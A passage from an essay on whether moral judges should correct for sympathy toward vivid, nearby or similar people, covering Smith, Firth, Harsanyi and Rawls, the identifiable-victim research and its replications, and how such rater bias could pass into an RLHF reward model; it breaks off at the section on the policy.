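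Smith's remedy was general rules. We judge other people's conduct without the bias we have toward our own, and when an act disgusts us and everyone around us, we resolve never to do anything like it. The rule comes from these reactions, which don't depend on it. Someone who watches a man murder a trusting friend for money is horrified before thinking of any rule. But a person who has already adopted the rule can rely on it when his own anger or greed would mislead him.

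Written guidelines could help a rater in the same way, because the people who write them need not have just read about Ellie. But Smith thought only the rules of justice could be exact. How to use $5,000 to help sick children is a question of beneficence, where he expected rules to be loose and have many exceptions.

### A spectator with local prejudices

These rules also open Smith's theory to its main objection. We form both the rules and the spectator from the reactions of the people around us. If a whole society despises some group, its members may imagine a spectator who despises that group too. He would be informed by the society's standards and have no personal stake, but his verdict would still be prejudiced.

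Some of Adam Smith's readers think the spectator represents little more than a community's views. Ben-Moshe cites T. D. Campbell, who takes the spectator to represent the normal reaction of a group member watching the others. In *The Fair and Impartial Spectator*, the economist Vernon Smith (2016) uses the spectator to explain how people learn to follow rules that their neighbours approve of, as players learn to avoid fouls. He adds, following the linguist Anna Wierzbicka, that even "fairness" is a peculiarly English idea with no equivalent in other European languages. This reading may accurately describe how people become sociable, but a rule that all the neighbours approve of can still be unjust to an outsider.

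Adam Smith knew that custom could do this. He thought it natural for manners to vary, so that politeness Russians might find excessive would seem rude at the French court. But he believed that custom could make people accept almost any particular practice. His example was the killing of newborn babies, which nearly all the Greek states permitted and even Plato and Aristotle accepted. He noted how often people excuse a thing by saying that it is commonly done. He took some comfort in thinking that no society could survive if its members behaved like this in general, but a society can survive for centuries while treating one group of people terribly.

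Smith's own chapter on custom illustrates the problem. In it he attacked slavery, calling the enslaved Africans heroes and their European masters the refuse of the jails. A few pages later he claimed that "barbarians" everywhere acquire habits of falsehood.

Amartya Sen, in *The Idea of Justice* (2009), draws on Smith for a remedy he calls open impartiality, in which a group considers the views of people elsewhere as well as those of its own members. He calls impartiality closed when the group considers only its members' views, however fairly it treats them. Sen wants outsiders consulted partly because a decision may affect them, and partly because they may question what everyone inside takes for granted. They have no vote, and the group has to consider their arguments but need not accept them. Consulting outsiders would bring the families of the fifty children into the discussion. It would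 have done less for an infant in Athens, because most of the neighbouring states had the same custom and were unlikely to object to it.

Ben-Moshe relies more on imagination. In his reconstruction, people first form a societal spectator, who knows the facts and applies their society's standards fairly. Some can then form a universal spectator, who considers everyone affected by an action. The universal spectator leaves many local customs alone, including Russian and French manners, but forbids practices such as slavery and genocide.

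People reach this second standpoint gradually. A slaveholder might learn more about the people he has enslaved and imagine himself in their situation. His idea of an impartial judge would then begin to include their interests. This would help him imagine being one of them, with their point of view rather than his own, until he saw that his interests mattered no more than theirs. Ben-Moshe calls the theory "modest" because people can approach this standpoint through ordinary experience, without having to imagine an all-knowing observer like Firth's.

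Ben-Moshe's example is John Newton, an English slave-ship captain who became an abolitionist. In a 1788 essay, Newton disputed the claim that African women had no delicate feelings, citing what he had seen while living among them. He asked readers to imagine the terror of men who had never seen the sea and thought their captors had bought them to eat. Knowledge and sympathy work together in these passages, as Ben-Moshe says. But Newton had left the sea in 1754, more than thirty years before the essay, and he already knew much of what it describes when he was captaining slave ships. Living close to the victims evidently wasn't enough to change his mind at the time.

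Ben-Moshe grants that his account describes a possible path that not everyone will take. He assumes only that people already want moral judgments to be impartial in some way, as slaveholders might when they settle a dispute among themselves. A slaveholder could want this and still refuse to extend impartiality to the people he enslaves. Sympathy with them might change his mind, but partial sympathy is weakest toward the people he excludes.

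### Hutcheson and de Grouchy

Hutcheson, who taught Smith at Glasgow, looked for the correction within benevolence. In his *Inquiry* of 1725 he compared benevolence to gravity, which may reach every body in the universe but grows stronger as bodies come closer. He later distinguished particular passions, such as pity for someone in front of us, from a calm desire for the happiness of all. He thought our moral sense approves of both, but most of the calm, universal kind. He also thought that when two actions would give each person equal happiness, the one that reaches more people is better. Of the three philosophers, he most clearly supports the answer about the fifty children, since he would class pity for Ellie as a particular passion and he counts how many people are helped. But if Smith was right about the man who snores through the earthquake, calm benevolence is too weak to govern what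 people do, though it might be enough for a rater, who only has to choose between two answers.

Sophie de Grouchy, who translated Smith's book into French, added her own *Letters on Sympathy* to the translation in 1798. She thought that Smith had described sympathy but not explained its origin, which she traced to an infant's dependence on the people who feed and comfort it. She therefore believed that upbringing could strengthen or stunt sympathy. She recalled how her mother had taken her to visit the poor and the sick, and urged parents and teachers to give children similar experience, so that they would learn to reflect on suffering they could not see. She also blamed institutions for weakening sympathy. Where laws protect great inequalities, she argued, the rich hardly recognise the poor as people like themselves, and they profit from treating them unjustly. She wanted to reform those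 laws so that people would have less reason to be unjust and fewer barriers to sympathy.

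## Can an ideal observer be specified, and would one reject all partiality?

Smith left hard cases to a spectator whom each of us has to imagine, so two people who disagree can each imagine one who supports their view. In the twentieth century, the philosopher Roderick Firth and the economist John Harsanyi tried to be more exact. Firth listed the traits a perfect moral judge would have, and Harsanyi derived a formula for how an impartial judge would rank outcomes.

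### Firth's list of traits

In *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952), Firth proposed that to call an act wrong is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way, roughly by disapproving. The observer knows all the non-ethical facts, can imagine everyone's experience, and is disinterested, dispassionate, consistent and otherwise normal. The definition would be circular if the observer also knew which acts were wrong. Firth accepted that any plausible description of such an observer would also partly describe God.

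Full knowledge and full imagination both counteract the bias towards vivid cases. An observer who knew everything would know as much about each of the fifty children abroad as about Ellie. But people can know a fact and remain unmoved by it, so Firth added omnipercipience, the power to picture every fact as vividly as if perceiving it. He mentioned the suggestion that we fail to treat strangers like brothers because we can't imagine their joys and sorrows as vividly as our brothers'. If Hume was right that nearness and similarity increase sympathy by making feelings vivid, omnipercipience would weaken those biases too.

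Firth dealt with nearness more directly by making the observer disinterested and dispassionate. A disinterested observer has no interests that we could describe only by naming a particular person or thing, or by using words like "my" and "here". He can want children to keep their sight, but not especially the children in his own town. A dispassionate observer has no emotions, such as jealousy, self-love or personal hatred, that are directed at particular people as such.

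These two traits also prevent the observer from favouring people because they resemble him, but they don't remove every group bias. An observer could feel less for people of a certain skin colour, whatever his own colour, and we could describe that preference without naming anyone. Firth would have to hope that full knowledge and imagination would remove it.

Consistency alone removes none of the three biases. A consistent observer reacts the same way whenever he considers the same act, so someone who always favours the vivid child would count as consistent. Consistency does rule out a rater who prefers the answer about Ellie on Monday and the other answer on Friday. Firth made his observer "otherwise normal" so that the observer would still have human reactions, but being normal doesn't correct any of the biases either.

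Firth left love and compassion out of his ideal observer. He thought they help a judge only through their close connection with knowledge and disinterestedness, which the observer already has. Campbell (2018), in *The Benevolent Ideal Observer Theory*, points out that a vindictive observer could use a powerful imagination to work out how to hurt people. Campbell's own observer cares impartially about the welfare of every conscious creature, and Campbell argues that such an observer doesn't need an extraordinary imagination. Someone who hates beetroot chips can still buy them for a friend he cares about, because he knows the friend likes them. This is encouraging for raters, who can learn that each of fifty strangers would go blind even though they can't picture all fifty as vividly as one well-described child.

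Firth required the ideal observer to know every fact because he saw no way to say which facts are relevant without relying on the idea of an ideal observer. The philosopher Richard Brandt suggested that the relevant facts are those that would change the observer's reaction. Firth replied with the case of a man who breaks off an engagement by marrying someone else. An observer who had never heard of the engagement would not react to news of the marriage, so Brandt's test would count the marriage as irrelevant. Campbell repaired the test by adding and removing facts in every possible order, and counting a fact as relevant if removing it ever makes a difference. Nobody could carry out this procedure, but it defines relevance without circularity. It assumes, however, that the observer is already impartial. If we applied it to the rater who prefers the answer about Ellie, Ellie's drawings of horses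 might count as relevant.

### Could two ideal observers disagree?

Firth's definition settles a question only if all ideal observers would react alike. If one would disapprove of giving the money to Ellie's family and another would approve, the gift is neither right nor wrong on his definition. Normal people differ in temperament, so two otherwise normal observers might too. One might admire loyalty within any community, while the other might be moved more by the number of children.

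Brandt accepted a relativist version of ideal observer theory in an exchange with Firth. Ben-Moshe reports that Thomas Carson thought the theory would support a position between objectivism and relativism if ideal observers would agree about only some issues. Taliaferro (2005), in *Ideal Observer Theories of Ethics*, describes this view alongside his own earlier argument that we have no reason to expect disagreement. He may be right about this for torture, but loyalty to neighbours is a harder case, because thoughtful people who agree on the facts still disagree about it, though none of them is an ideal observer.

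Campbell leaves less room for disagreement by replacing "otherwise normal" with "otherwise minimal". His observer has the simplest psychology that allows him to be informed, rational and benevolent, so he has no further temperament that could influence his verdict. But this builds much of the answer into the observer. Jonathan Harrison had complained that philosophers redefine the ideal observer until he approves of what they already approve of. Campbell replies that he is recommending a better concept of moral value, not analysing the ordinary one, so we should judge his concept by how well it works. He also says openly that his observer is impartial by stipulation. The observer would therefore favour the fifty children, but we couldn't use that verdict as independent evidence that each child should count equally.

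Even if all ideal observers agreed, we would still have to find out what they thought. Sayre-McCord doubted that we could. Kawall (2006), in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, replies that we need only predict the observer's reactions, just as we can predict a bat's behaviour without echolocating ourselves. He thinks informed people of good character can usually do this reliably, using ordinary methods such as talking to others who may notice their prejudices. Kawall's argument works well for torture, where we can explain why anyone impartial would disapprove. But in the $5,000 case, two conscientious raters could make opposite predictions, and we have no record of the observer's verdicts to check them against.

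### Harsanyi's equal chance of being anyone

Harsanyi described his theory as a modern restatement of Smith's, but his observer does not need to be benevolent. He ranks outcomes as he would if he had an equal chance of being each person affected, with that person's circumstances and tastes. Harsanyi argued that a rational observer in this position would rank them by average utility:

W = (1/n) × (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ)

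Here n is the number of people, and uᵢ is person i's utility, a number representing how highly they rank the outcome. To derive the formula, Harsanyi treated each outcome as a lottery in which the observer has a 1/n chance of living each person's life. He assumed that a rational observer values a lottery by multiplying each possible result's utility by its probability and adding these up. He also assumed that an observer who imagines being person i adopts i's preferences and so uses i's utility. The formula follows if everyone's utilities are on a common scale.

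If we consider only the 51 children and count sight as 1 and blindness as 0, paying for Ellie's treatment gives an average of 1/51, and paying for the programme gives 50/51. Even a selfish observer would choose the programme, because he would be far more likely to keep his sight. Hume left open how much less a distant child should count, but in Harsanyi's formula a distant child counts the same as Ellie. If we added the grief of Ellie's parents, we would also have to add the grief of fifty other families.

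The assumption about lotteries depends on several axioms of rational choice. According to *utilitarianism with and without expected utility*, the continuity axiom implies that no good is infinitely more valuable than any other. Someone who would refuse even the slightest extra risk of death for any amount of money would violate it. According to the same article, the argument applies only when the probabilities are objective or people agree on them.

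Harsanyi also needs the observer to adopt other people's preferences at full strength. The British philosopher R. M. Hare argued that anyone who fully imagines another person's situation will do this. He claimed that I can't really know what it is like for a man to break his neck unless I am as averse as he is to the same thing happening to me in his place. *Perspective Taking and Moral Evaluation* (Herold, 2014) discusses several objections to this claim. Bernard Williams observed that if his house caught fire, he would want above all to get out with his family. His present preference, which leads him to take precautions, is much weaker, and he thought it would be irrational for it to be as strong. Herold adds that when we imagine being someone who longs to assault another person, we don't come to want the assault to happen. Hare could answer that these people have not fully imagined the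 situation, but this would make his claim very hard to test.

The observer then has to compare different people's utilities. Economists usually measure utility by looking at which gambles a person would accept, a method that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed. The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit. Suppose a treatment would raise Ana's utility by 1 or Ben's by 2. The formula favours Ben. If we multiply all of Ana's numbers by three, they describe her choices just as well, but the formula now favours her. Harsanyi's observer can fix the units by deciding how being Ana with the treatment compares with being Ben with it. But two observers may decide differently and so disagree about the ranking, as Firth's observers might.

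Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that these numbers might not measure well-being even if everyone's were on a common scale. According to the objection, as Greaves states it in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Harsanyi may have shown that overall good is a sum of von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, but not that these utilities have any connection with well-being, so utilitarianism does not follow.

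Suppose we could measure well-being directly, and everyone is averse to risk, so that their utility is the square root of their well-being. One policy leaves one person with a well-being of 100 and another with 0. A second policy leaves them both with 36. A utilitarian would choose the first policy because it produces more total well-being, 100 against 72, but Harsanyi's observer prefers the second because it produces more total utility, 12 against 10.

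Greaves defends Harsanyi by denying that "well-being" already refers to a precise quantity that we could compare with these utilities. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) instead start with a utilitarian ranking of outcomes that involve no risk, and assume that we can extend it to lotteries under Harsanyi's conditions. They prove that any observer who meets the conditions will rank outcomes by a weighted utilitarian sum. Their result doesn't by itself rule out partiality, because the weights could differ from person to person. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, examines another defence, by John Broome and Mathias Risse. Weymark grants that they noticed a feature of the theory that he and Sen had overlooked, but finds their defence inadequate.

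This dispute makes little difference to the $5,000 case. Each child stands to lose their sight, so any scale that ranks sight above blindness will favour the fifty, as long as we use the same scale for every child. The choice of scale would matter if the programme treated fifty mild infections instead.

### Does the spectator merge separate people?

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls objected to the way such an observer combines people's interests. A sensible patient may accept a painful operation today for better health next year, and Rawls argued that classical utilitarians apply this reasoning to a whole society. Their perfectly sympathetic spectator experiences everyone's desires as if they were his own, combines them into a single system, and satisfies as much of it as possible. But the patient who suffers the operation also gets the benefit, while someone the spectator harms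 to help others may get nothing. Rawls concluded that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons".

Rawls himself proposed that people should choose principles of justice without knowing who they will be. Harsanyi's position is similar, but Rawls did not let people assume an equal chance of being anyone. He thought they would refuse to gamble on a principle that might sacrifice them for higher average welfare. They wouldn't need sympathy to refuse, because each would be protecting his own prospects.

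The charge doesn't fit Smith's spectator well, since he does not simply add up benefits. Ben-Moshe argues that the spectator compares my interests as seen from my perspective with yours as seen from yours, without ever combining the two perspectives. But Smith avoids the charge partly by giving no formula, so he also has no definite answer about the $5,000.

Rawls's objection is strongest when many small benefits outweigh a terrible loss to one person, but in the $5,000 case each of the fifty children has as much to lose as Ellie. Some philosophers still deny that we must save the greater number in such cases. John Taurek argued in 1977 that if we could save either one stranger or five, we might as well toss a coin, because nobody would suffer a loss five times as great as anyone else's. A rater who agreed could reasonably be undecided between the two answers, but Taurek's argument would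 not support choosing Ellie because of her drawings.

### Partial approval and approval of partiality

Suppose a mother has one dose of medicine and gives it to her daughter instead of to a stranger's son who is just as ill. A judge who approves because he is fond of the daughter is being partial. But a judge who knows neither family may also approve, because he thinks parents should put their own children first, and his approval of her partiality is impartial. Kawall, following Cynthia Stark, notes that an impartial, all-knowing observer could likewise approve when people favour those they love.

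We can tell the two judges apart by changing who is related to whom. Suppose the first judge comes from the mother's town and approves of her choice. He should also approve when a foreign mother favours her son over a child from his town. If he condemns the foreign mother, his approval of the first mother depended on his own attachments. A judge who approves of both mothers is applying one rule to both.

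The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* describes Brad Hooker's distinction between several places to look for impartiality. People can apply rules impartially, use impartial benevolence as a direct guide to decisions, or assess whether the content of the rules is impartial. The rule that parents should look after their own children first could pass the last test, and a judge could apply it impartially, even though parents who follow it don't make decisions by impartial benevolence.

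Philosophers disagree about why an impartial judge would accept such a rule. Campbell gives the utilitarian reason that the world tends to be better when parents care especially about their own children. Cottingham's *Impartiality* (1998) describes two other traditions. Kantians base impartiality on fairness and equal respect for persons, but tend to leave open how much partiality this permits. Aristotelians defend partiality as part of virtues, such as those involved in friendship, that we need in order to develop as human beings.

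In *Ethical credentials of partiality* (1997), Cottingham suggests that everyone can be special to someone, since each of us is at least potentially somebody's relative, friend or neighbour. Everyone can therefore be allowed to be partial on the same terms. On this view, Ellie's parents have a reason to spend their own $5,000 on her, and fifty other sets of parents have a similar reason to favour their own children. The rater has no such reason to favour any of the children, because the rater isn't related to them. The user's position is less clear, because the user shares a town with Ellie but may never have met her.

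### Does empathy mislead us?

Williams thought that an impartial justification could itself be a mistake. In *Persons, Character and Morality* (1976), he discussed a man who can save only one of two people in danger, one of them his wife. If the man is motivated by the thought that she is his wife and that it is permissible to save one's wife in such situations, he has "one thought too many". Williams believed that deep attachments give people reasons to go on living, so it would be absurd to require an impartial judge's permission to act on them.

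Defenders of the ideal observer can reply that the observer's approval makes the husband's act right, but the husband doesn't have to think about the observer. Kawall draws this distinction between a standard and a method for making decisions. The distinction probably wouldn't satisfy Williams, who doubted that morality always has the authority to rule on such attachments. But his argument does little to support the rater who prefers the answer about Ellie. The rater is judging someone else's advice, not saving a wife, and so has good reason to think about what is permissible.

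Peter Singer denied that distance matters in itself. In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), he argued that if we can prevent something very bad without giving up anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. Most people agree that we should wade into a shallow pond to save a drowning child, even if we ruin our clothes. Singer saw no moral difference between that child and one starving thousands of miles away. He later accepted impartial reasons for letting parents favour their own children, but found the case for favouring compatriots much weaker.

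Singer extends our duty to the child in the pond to distant children, but Michael Slote drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same example. In *The Ethics of Care and Empathy* (2007), he proposed that an act is wrong if it shows a lack of fully developed empathic concern for others. Even people with fully developed empathy respond more strongly to a danger they can see than to one they only know about. Slote took this weaker response to distant children as evidence of a weaker duty to them, so he thought it would be worse to walk past the pond than to fail to send money abroad.

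The psychologist Paul Bloom rejects Slote's use of empathy. In *Against Empathy* (2016), he compared empathy to a spotlight, which lights up one person and leaves others in the dark. He argued that it doesn't respond properly to the number of people affected and that it favours people who are attractive or similar to us. He recommended rational compassion, which means caring about people's welfare without sharing their feelings, and reasoning about how to help them. Like Campbell's benevolence, rational compassion does not depend on vivid imagination.

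Empathy's bias towards people like ourselves is a serious problem for Slote. If normal differences in empathy determine how much we owe people, he has to explain why seeing someone in danger should count but sharing someone's race should not. He can say that fully developed empathy would overcome racial bias, but then we need a way to tell which biases it would overcome, and we can't find out by consulting our own empathy. Bloom has to explain what would make people care about strangers if they never shared anyone's feelings. De Grouchy thought that children learn this concern by meeting people who suffer. Even if she was right, empathy might help teach concern and still be a poor guide to dividing money.

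### A test for which differences to correct

Despite these disagreements, we can build a test from the positions above. We change a detail that makes the rater feel more for one affected party than for another, while keeping what everyone stands to gain or lose the same. If the rater's verdict changes, we ask whether the detail gives the user a special reason to help that person. If the detail only connects the person with the rater, or makes the answer more moving, the verdict needs correcting. If the detail connects the person with the user, we state the favouritism as a general rule, without names, and ask whether a judge with no ties to anyone would accept it for all users, including when it works against people the rater cares about.

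Favoring Ellie because of her drawings fails this test, since they give the user no special reason to pay for her treatment rather than another child's. Slote might not disagree, because the user and the rater have only read about Ellie and cannot see her. A rater's preference for children who speak the rater's own language also fails. If Ellie were the user's daughter, the rule that parents may put their own children first would probably pass, and a developer who trained a model to ignore it would be removing something most people value.

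The test depends on a contested moral view when Ellie is only the user's neighbour. Singer would want a strong impartial reason for favouring her, while Smith thought we owe neighbours some small services before we owe them to others. The disagreement matters most when the numbers are equal, such as when the $5,000 could treat either Ellie or one child abroad. A rater who chose Ellie because she lived in the user's town would be mistaken on Singer's view but might be reasonable on Smith's. An experiment could show that her address changed the rater's verdict, but it could not show whether her address should have mattered.

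## How strong are these biases in people?

Hume and Smith supported their claims about sympathy with everyday observations and imagined cases. Psychologists have since tested some of these claims by giving people money and asking whether they want to donate it. In early experiments, a vivid description of one child could more than double donations. Larger, more recent studies have found a much smaller effect or none. The evidence that people favour their own group has held up better.

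### One named child or millions of hungry people

Most research on vividness concerns the identifiable victim effect, the tendency to give more to one described person than to a statistically described group in equal need. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Sympathy and callousness*, paid 121 people at a university in Pennsylvania $5 each to fill in a survey about technology, then handed them a letter saying they could donate any of the money to Save the Children. Some letters had a photograph of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali who faced severe hunger. Others gave statistics, such as the more than three million children affected by food shortages in Malawi. People who read only the letter gave an average of $2.83 if it described Rokia and $1.17 if it gave statistics.

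Psychologists often divide the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, which here measures how much individual gifts vary. The result is an effect size called d. Here d is roughly 0.9, which is large. If gifts followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of Rokia's letter would give more than a randomly chosen reader of the statistics about 74 per cent of the time.

Distance can't explain the result, because Rokia and the other hungry children all lived in Africa. But the letters differed in more than vividness, since a donor might have thought that $5 would change Rokia's life but make no difference to a famine. An earlier experiment by Small and Loewenstein avoided this problem by asking for money to build a house for one needy family. People gave more if the charity had already selected the family than if it was about to select one, even though they learned nothing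 about the family in either case. So people may respond to the fact that a particular person needs help, as well as to vivid details about that person.

The other half of the 121 people read a short lesson about the effect before the letter. It contrasted the thousands of children who would die in car accidents that year with "Baby Jessica", who fell into a well in Texas and received over $700,000 from the public. They then gave an average of $1.36 to Rokia and $1.26 in response to the statistics. These amounts were closer than without the lesson, but only because people gave less to Rokia. Small and colleagues wondered whether readers had taken the statement that people give "more" to identified victims as a hint that they give too much. They tested another 99 people, and reworded the lesson for half of them to say that people react less strongly to statistics. The wording made no reliable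 difference.

Statistics and arithmetic both reduced gifts to Rokia. When Small and colleagues added statistics to her letter, the average gift fell from $2.38 to $1.43. In another experiment, people gave Rokia $1.19 after solving arithmetic problems and $2.34 after answering questions about their feelings. People who read statistics instead of her story gave about $1.50 after either task. Thinking analytically seemed to weaken sympathy for Rokia without increasing it for the people described by the statistics.

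Lee-Robbins and Adar (2026) found part of this pattern again in *Evaluating Affective Objectives*. They showed 460 people a video about the drought in Somalia and let them donate any part of a $2 bonus. Donations averaged $1.02 after stories and photographs of individuals, $0.86 after charts, and $0.75 after a mixture of the two. Only the gap between the stories and the mixture was statistically significant. The experiment supports the claim that statistics can weaken a story's appeal, but doesn't establish that stories raise more money than statistics alone.

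### One child or eight

The Rokia experiment compared one child with millions, so it couldn't show whether vivid details would also increase donations to a group. Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The "Identified Victim" Effect*, asked 247 students in Jerusalem how much they would give towards a drug that would save either one sick child or eight. The drug cost 1.5 million shekels in both cases. For the group, the students offered between 43 and 47 shekels on average, however much they knew about the children. For a single child, they offered an average of 47 shekels when they had no details and 84 when they had the child's name, age and photograph. When they had only the name and age, the average was 73, which was not reliably different from the average without details.

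The pattern was similar with real money. In *The singularity effect of identified victims in separate and joint evaluations*, Kogut and Ritov (2005) invited 153 students to donate from the 20 shekels they had just earned. The students gave an average of 10.7 shekels to one identified child and 5.0 to eight identified children. When the children were unidentified, the averages were 6.6 for one child and 8.2 for eight, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

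Kogut and Ritov also found that people reported more distress about one identified child than about eight, and that those who were more distressed tended to give more. Ratings of sympathy and compassion did not differ reliably between the two cases. Some donors may therefore have given partly to relieve their own distress, a possibility Kogut and Ritov leave open.

The preference for one child reversed when people saw both appeals together. In Kogut and Ritov's second experiment with real money, students who saw only one appeal gave on average 9.5 shekels to a single child or 5.6 to a group of seven. Other students saw both appeals side by side and could donate to only one. Counting those who gave nothing, these students gave an average of 5.3 shekels to the group and 2.3 to the single child. It's hard to judge whether seven children is a large number without something to compare it with.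 Kogut and Ritov cite a similar reversal in which people would pay more to save dolphins than to prevent skin cancer in farm workers, but only when they considered the two causes separately.

The preference for a single child may also depend on culture. Kogut, Slovic and Västfjäll (2015) studied Bedouin and Western Israeli participants in *Scope insensitivity in helping decisions*. Those with collectivist values, which emphasise people's dependence on one another, were more likely to give similar amounts to one child and to eight.

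### Numbness to large numbers

People can also neglect numbers when no victim is named. In a 1997 study by Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues, people preferred saving 4,500 lives out of 11,000 to saving 4,500 out of 250,000. Small (2010) describes this as valuing a single life much less when the population at risk is large. *Numbing or sensitization?*, by Ziano, Xiao and colleagues, set out to replicate the 1997 study. If raters react in the same way, mentioning that a million others have the disease might reduce support for the answer about the fifty children, although the programme would save just as many children's sight.

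Sometimes the number saved hardly matters either. Kogut and Ritov cite a survey in which people would pay only slightly more to protect 200,000 birds than 2,000, and another study in which people would not pay significantly more to save ten times as many human lives.

The meta-analysis *Helping one or helping many?* combined results from 95 samples, with a total of 13,259 people, and found that people tend to help larger groups less. People can also neglect numbers without preferring one victim to many. Someone who gives the same amount to eight children as to one gives each of the eight only an eighth as much.

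### Larger studies and failed replications

Many of these experiments had only a few dozen people in each condition. Small samples give unstable results, and journals are more likely to publish the striking ones, so the average published effect can be too large.

Lee and Feeley's meta-analysis of the identifiable victim effect combined 41 results. The average correlation between identifying a victim and receiving help was 0.05, or a d of about 0.10. For single identified victims the correlation was 0.10, or a d of about 0.20, and for identified groups it was slightly negative but not reliably different from zero. Even the effect for single victims is less than a quarter of what Small and colleagues found with Rokia. (*Narrative over Numbers* (Raiyan, 2026), which runs similar tests on language models, mistakenly reports the human correlation of 0.10 for single victims as d = 0.10.)

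Later work casts doubt on even this small effect. When Maier and colleagues reanalysed Lee and Feeley's data to correct for publication bias, the estimated correlation fell to 0.002, according to *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect* (Majumder, Tai and colleagues, 2024). The three studies best able to detect a small effect, including one with 12,802 participants, all found almost nothing.

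Maier and colleagues also repeated the Rokia experiment in a preregistered study with hypothetical donations. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, classes the attempt as failed. Whether people read about an identified child or about statistics explained essentially none of the variation in their donations. The margin of error allowed for at most 0.3 per cent of the variation, equivalent to a d of about 0.1.

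Majumder and colleagues repeated one of the experiments comparing one child with a group of eight, using 1,835 Americans instead of the original 112 students. They found no sign that identification helps a single child more than a group. People offered an average of about $3 out of a hypothetical $5 in every condition, and many offered the full $5, so the $5 limit may have hidden some differences.

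The Rokia replication may have failed because it used hypothetical money, whereas the original donors gave real money. That explains the other failure less well, because the students in that original experiment also made hypothetical offers. Vividness may still matter in some settings, perhaps when donors see a photograph and give real money, but an effect as large as the first experiments reported now seems unlikely.

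### Favouring one's own group

Majumder and colleagues told some American participants that the children were American and others that they were Russian. The second group offered less (d = 0.24) and reported less distress and sympathy. The difference is modest, but it comes from a large preregistered experiment that found no effect of vividness or number. However, the experiment can't separate similarity from political rivalry, and people might have treated children from a friendlier country differently.

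Rivalry seems to matter a good deal. Cikara, Bruneau and colleagues (2014), in *Their Pain Gives Us Pleasure*, put people into competing teams and described everyday good and bad events happening to members of each. People felt less empathy for members of the other team, and more pleasure at their misfortunes, even though the events had nothing to do with the competition. A further comparison with people who belonged to neither team suggested that the bias came more from coldness towards rivals than from extra warmth towards teammates. A rater might therefore be quite fair to an unfamiliar country but unfair to one they see as an enemy.

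There is less evidence that physical distance is a separate cause. Nagel and Waldmann (2013), in *Deconfounding Distance Effects in Judgments of Moral Obligation*, point out that people nearby are also usually members of our own group, easier to help, and known to us more directly. In five experiments that held such factors constant, distance alone did not change how strongly people felt obliged to help. This fits Hume's idea that nearness works by making another person's feelings vivid, although he thought nearness alone could make them vivid. If Ellie's address influences a rater, that may be because the rater sees her as one of the user's own people.

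### When empathy makes people unfair

People giving away their own money can favor one charity without being unfair to anyone, since they have no duty to treat all charities alike. Batson, Klein and colleagues (1995), in *Immorality from Empathy-Induced Altruism*, tested a decision in which helping one child meant wronging others. Participants heard an interview with Sheri, a terminally ill ten-year-old waiting for a treatment that would make her more comfortable. Some tried to imagine how she felt, and others tried to stay objective. All of them could then move her up the waiting list, ahead of children with stronger claims. About three quarters of those who had imagined her feelings did so, compared with a third of the others. Kogut and Ritov describe such participants as knowingly giving up fairness to others.

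The participants in this experiment, like raters, were deciding how someone else's resources should be used. They were also told to imagine Sheri's feelings. Few rating instructions include this, though a moving answer might encourage it. The result shows that empathy can override fairness when people deliberately imagine a child's feelings, but not how often that happens when they only read about the child.

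### From donors to raters

The bias that these studies give most reason to expect in raters is favouritism towards their own group, especially over a rival group. Raters may also give too little weight to the number of people affected, particularly when they see one answer at a time. It is much less certain that a few vivid details will change their verdicts. Most chatbot answers consist of text, and in Lee and Feeley's meta-analysis the identifiable victim effect was close to zero in studies without photographs. (It was small in studies with them too, and the difference between the two kinds of study was not significant.)

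Donation experiments are weak evidence about these biases in raters, partly because most show each person only one appeal. A rater who compares the answer about Ellie with the answer about the fifty children is more like Kogut and Ritov's students who had to choose between two appeals. Those students gave more to the group, but they saw photographs of every child, whereas the rater has details only about Ellie. A user who clicks thumbs-up has seen just one answer, so the bias towards a single child might be stronger in that kind of feedback.

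Raters also have different motives from donors. They give up nothing by choosing an answer, so they have no reason to be less generous when the need looks hopeless. Their choice also doesn't help any child, so it would do little to relieve their own distress.

Doctors who recommend treatment are in some ways more like raters, because they advise on other people's problems. Kogut and Ritov report that doctors in a 1990 study by Redelmeier and Tversky were more likely to order an extra test for an individual patient than for a member of a group of similar patients. DeKay and colleagues later failed to reproduce the finding in two studies. Patients in all these studies were identified by initials at most, so the results are little evidence of how people respond to a child described as fully as Ellie.

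Raters usually also judge other things that vary between answers, such as accuracy and clarity. A rater who feels more for a named child may still reject the answer about her because it gets the cost of her treatment wrong.

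## How would a bias in raters' sympathy reach the trained model?

Training can greatly amplify a bias in sympathy, even one that changes only a few in every hundred of the raters' verdicts. A reward model that predicts the raters' choices well will score vivid answers slightly higher, and optimisation can then make the policy give such answers much more often.

### From the raters' choices to a reward

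Suppose each response has a quality q, which covers everything that ought to count in its favour, and a vividness v. Unbiased raters would respond only to q. Suppose that real raters also respond to v, and prefer response 1 to response 2 with probability

sigmoid((q₁ − q₂) + b(v₁ − v₂))

The number b measures how much vividness sways raters, and it is zero if they are unbiased. We could study nearness or similarity the same way by letting v stand for one of those instead.

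From the two scores r₁ and r₂, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts sigmoid(r₁ − r₂). With enough comparisons, a sufficiently flexible reward model will match the raters' probabilities, which it can do only if r₁ − r₂ equals the whole expression inside the sigmoid. So it learns

r = q + bv

plus a constant that makes no difference. Nothing has gone wrong in the fitting. The reward model's job is to predict choices, and vividness helps to predict them.

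Suppose the $5,000 could treat either Ellie or one child abroad, and that the two answers are equally good. If 60% of raters prefer the vivid answer about Ellie, it scores higher by the natural logarithm of the odds in its favour, log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4.

Unbiased raters who thought the answer about Ellie was slightly better would have made the same choices. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) describes a similar problem. A biased user in one setting makes the same choices as an unbiased user in a rescaled version of that setting, so nobody can tell them apart just by watching.

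### From the reward to the policy

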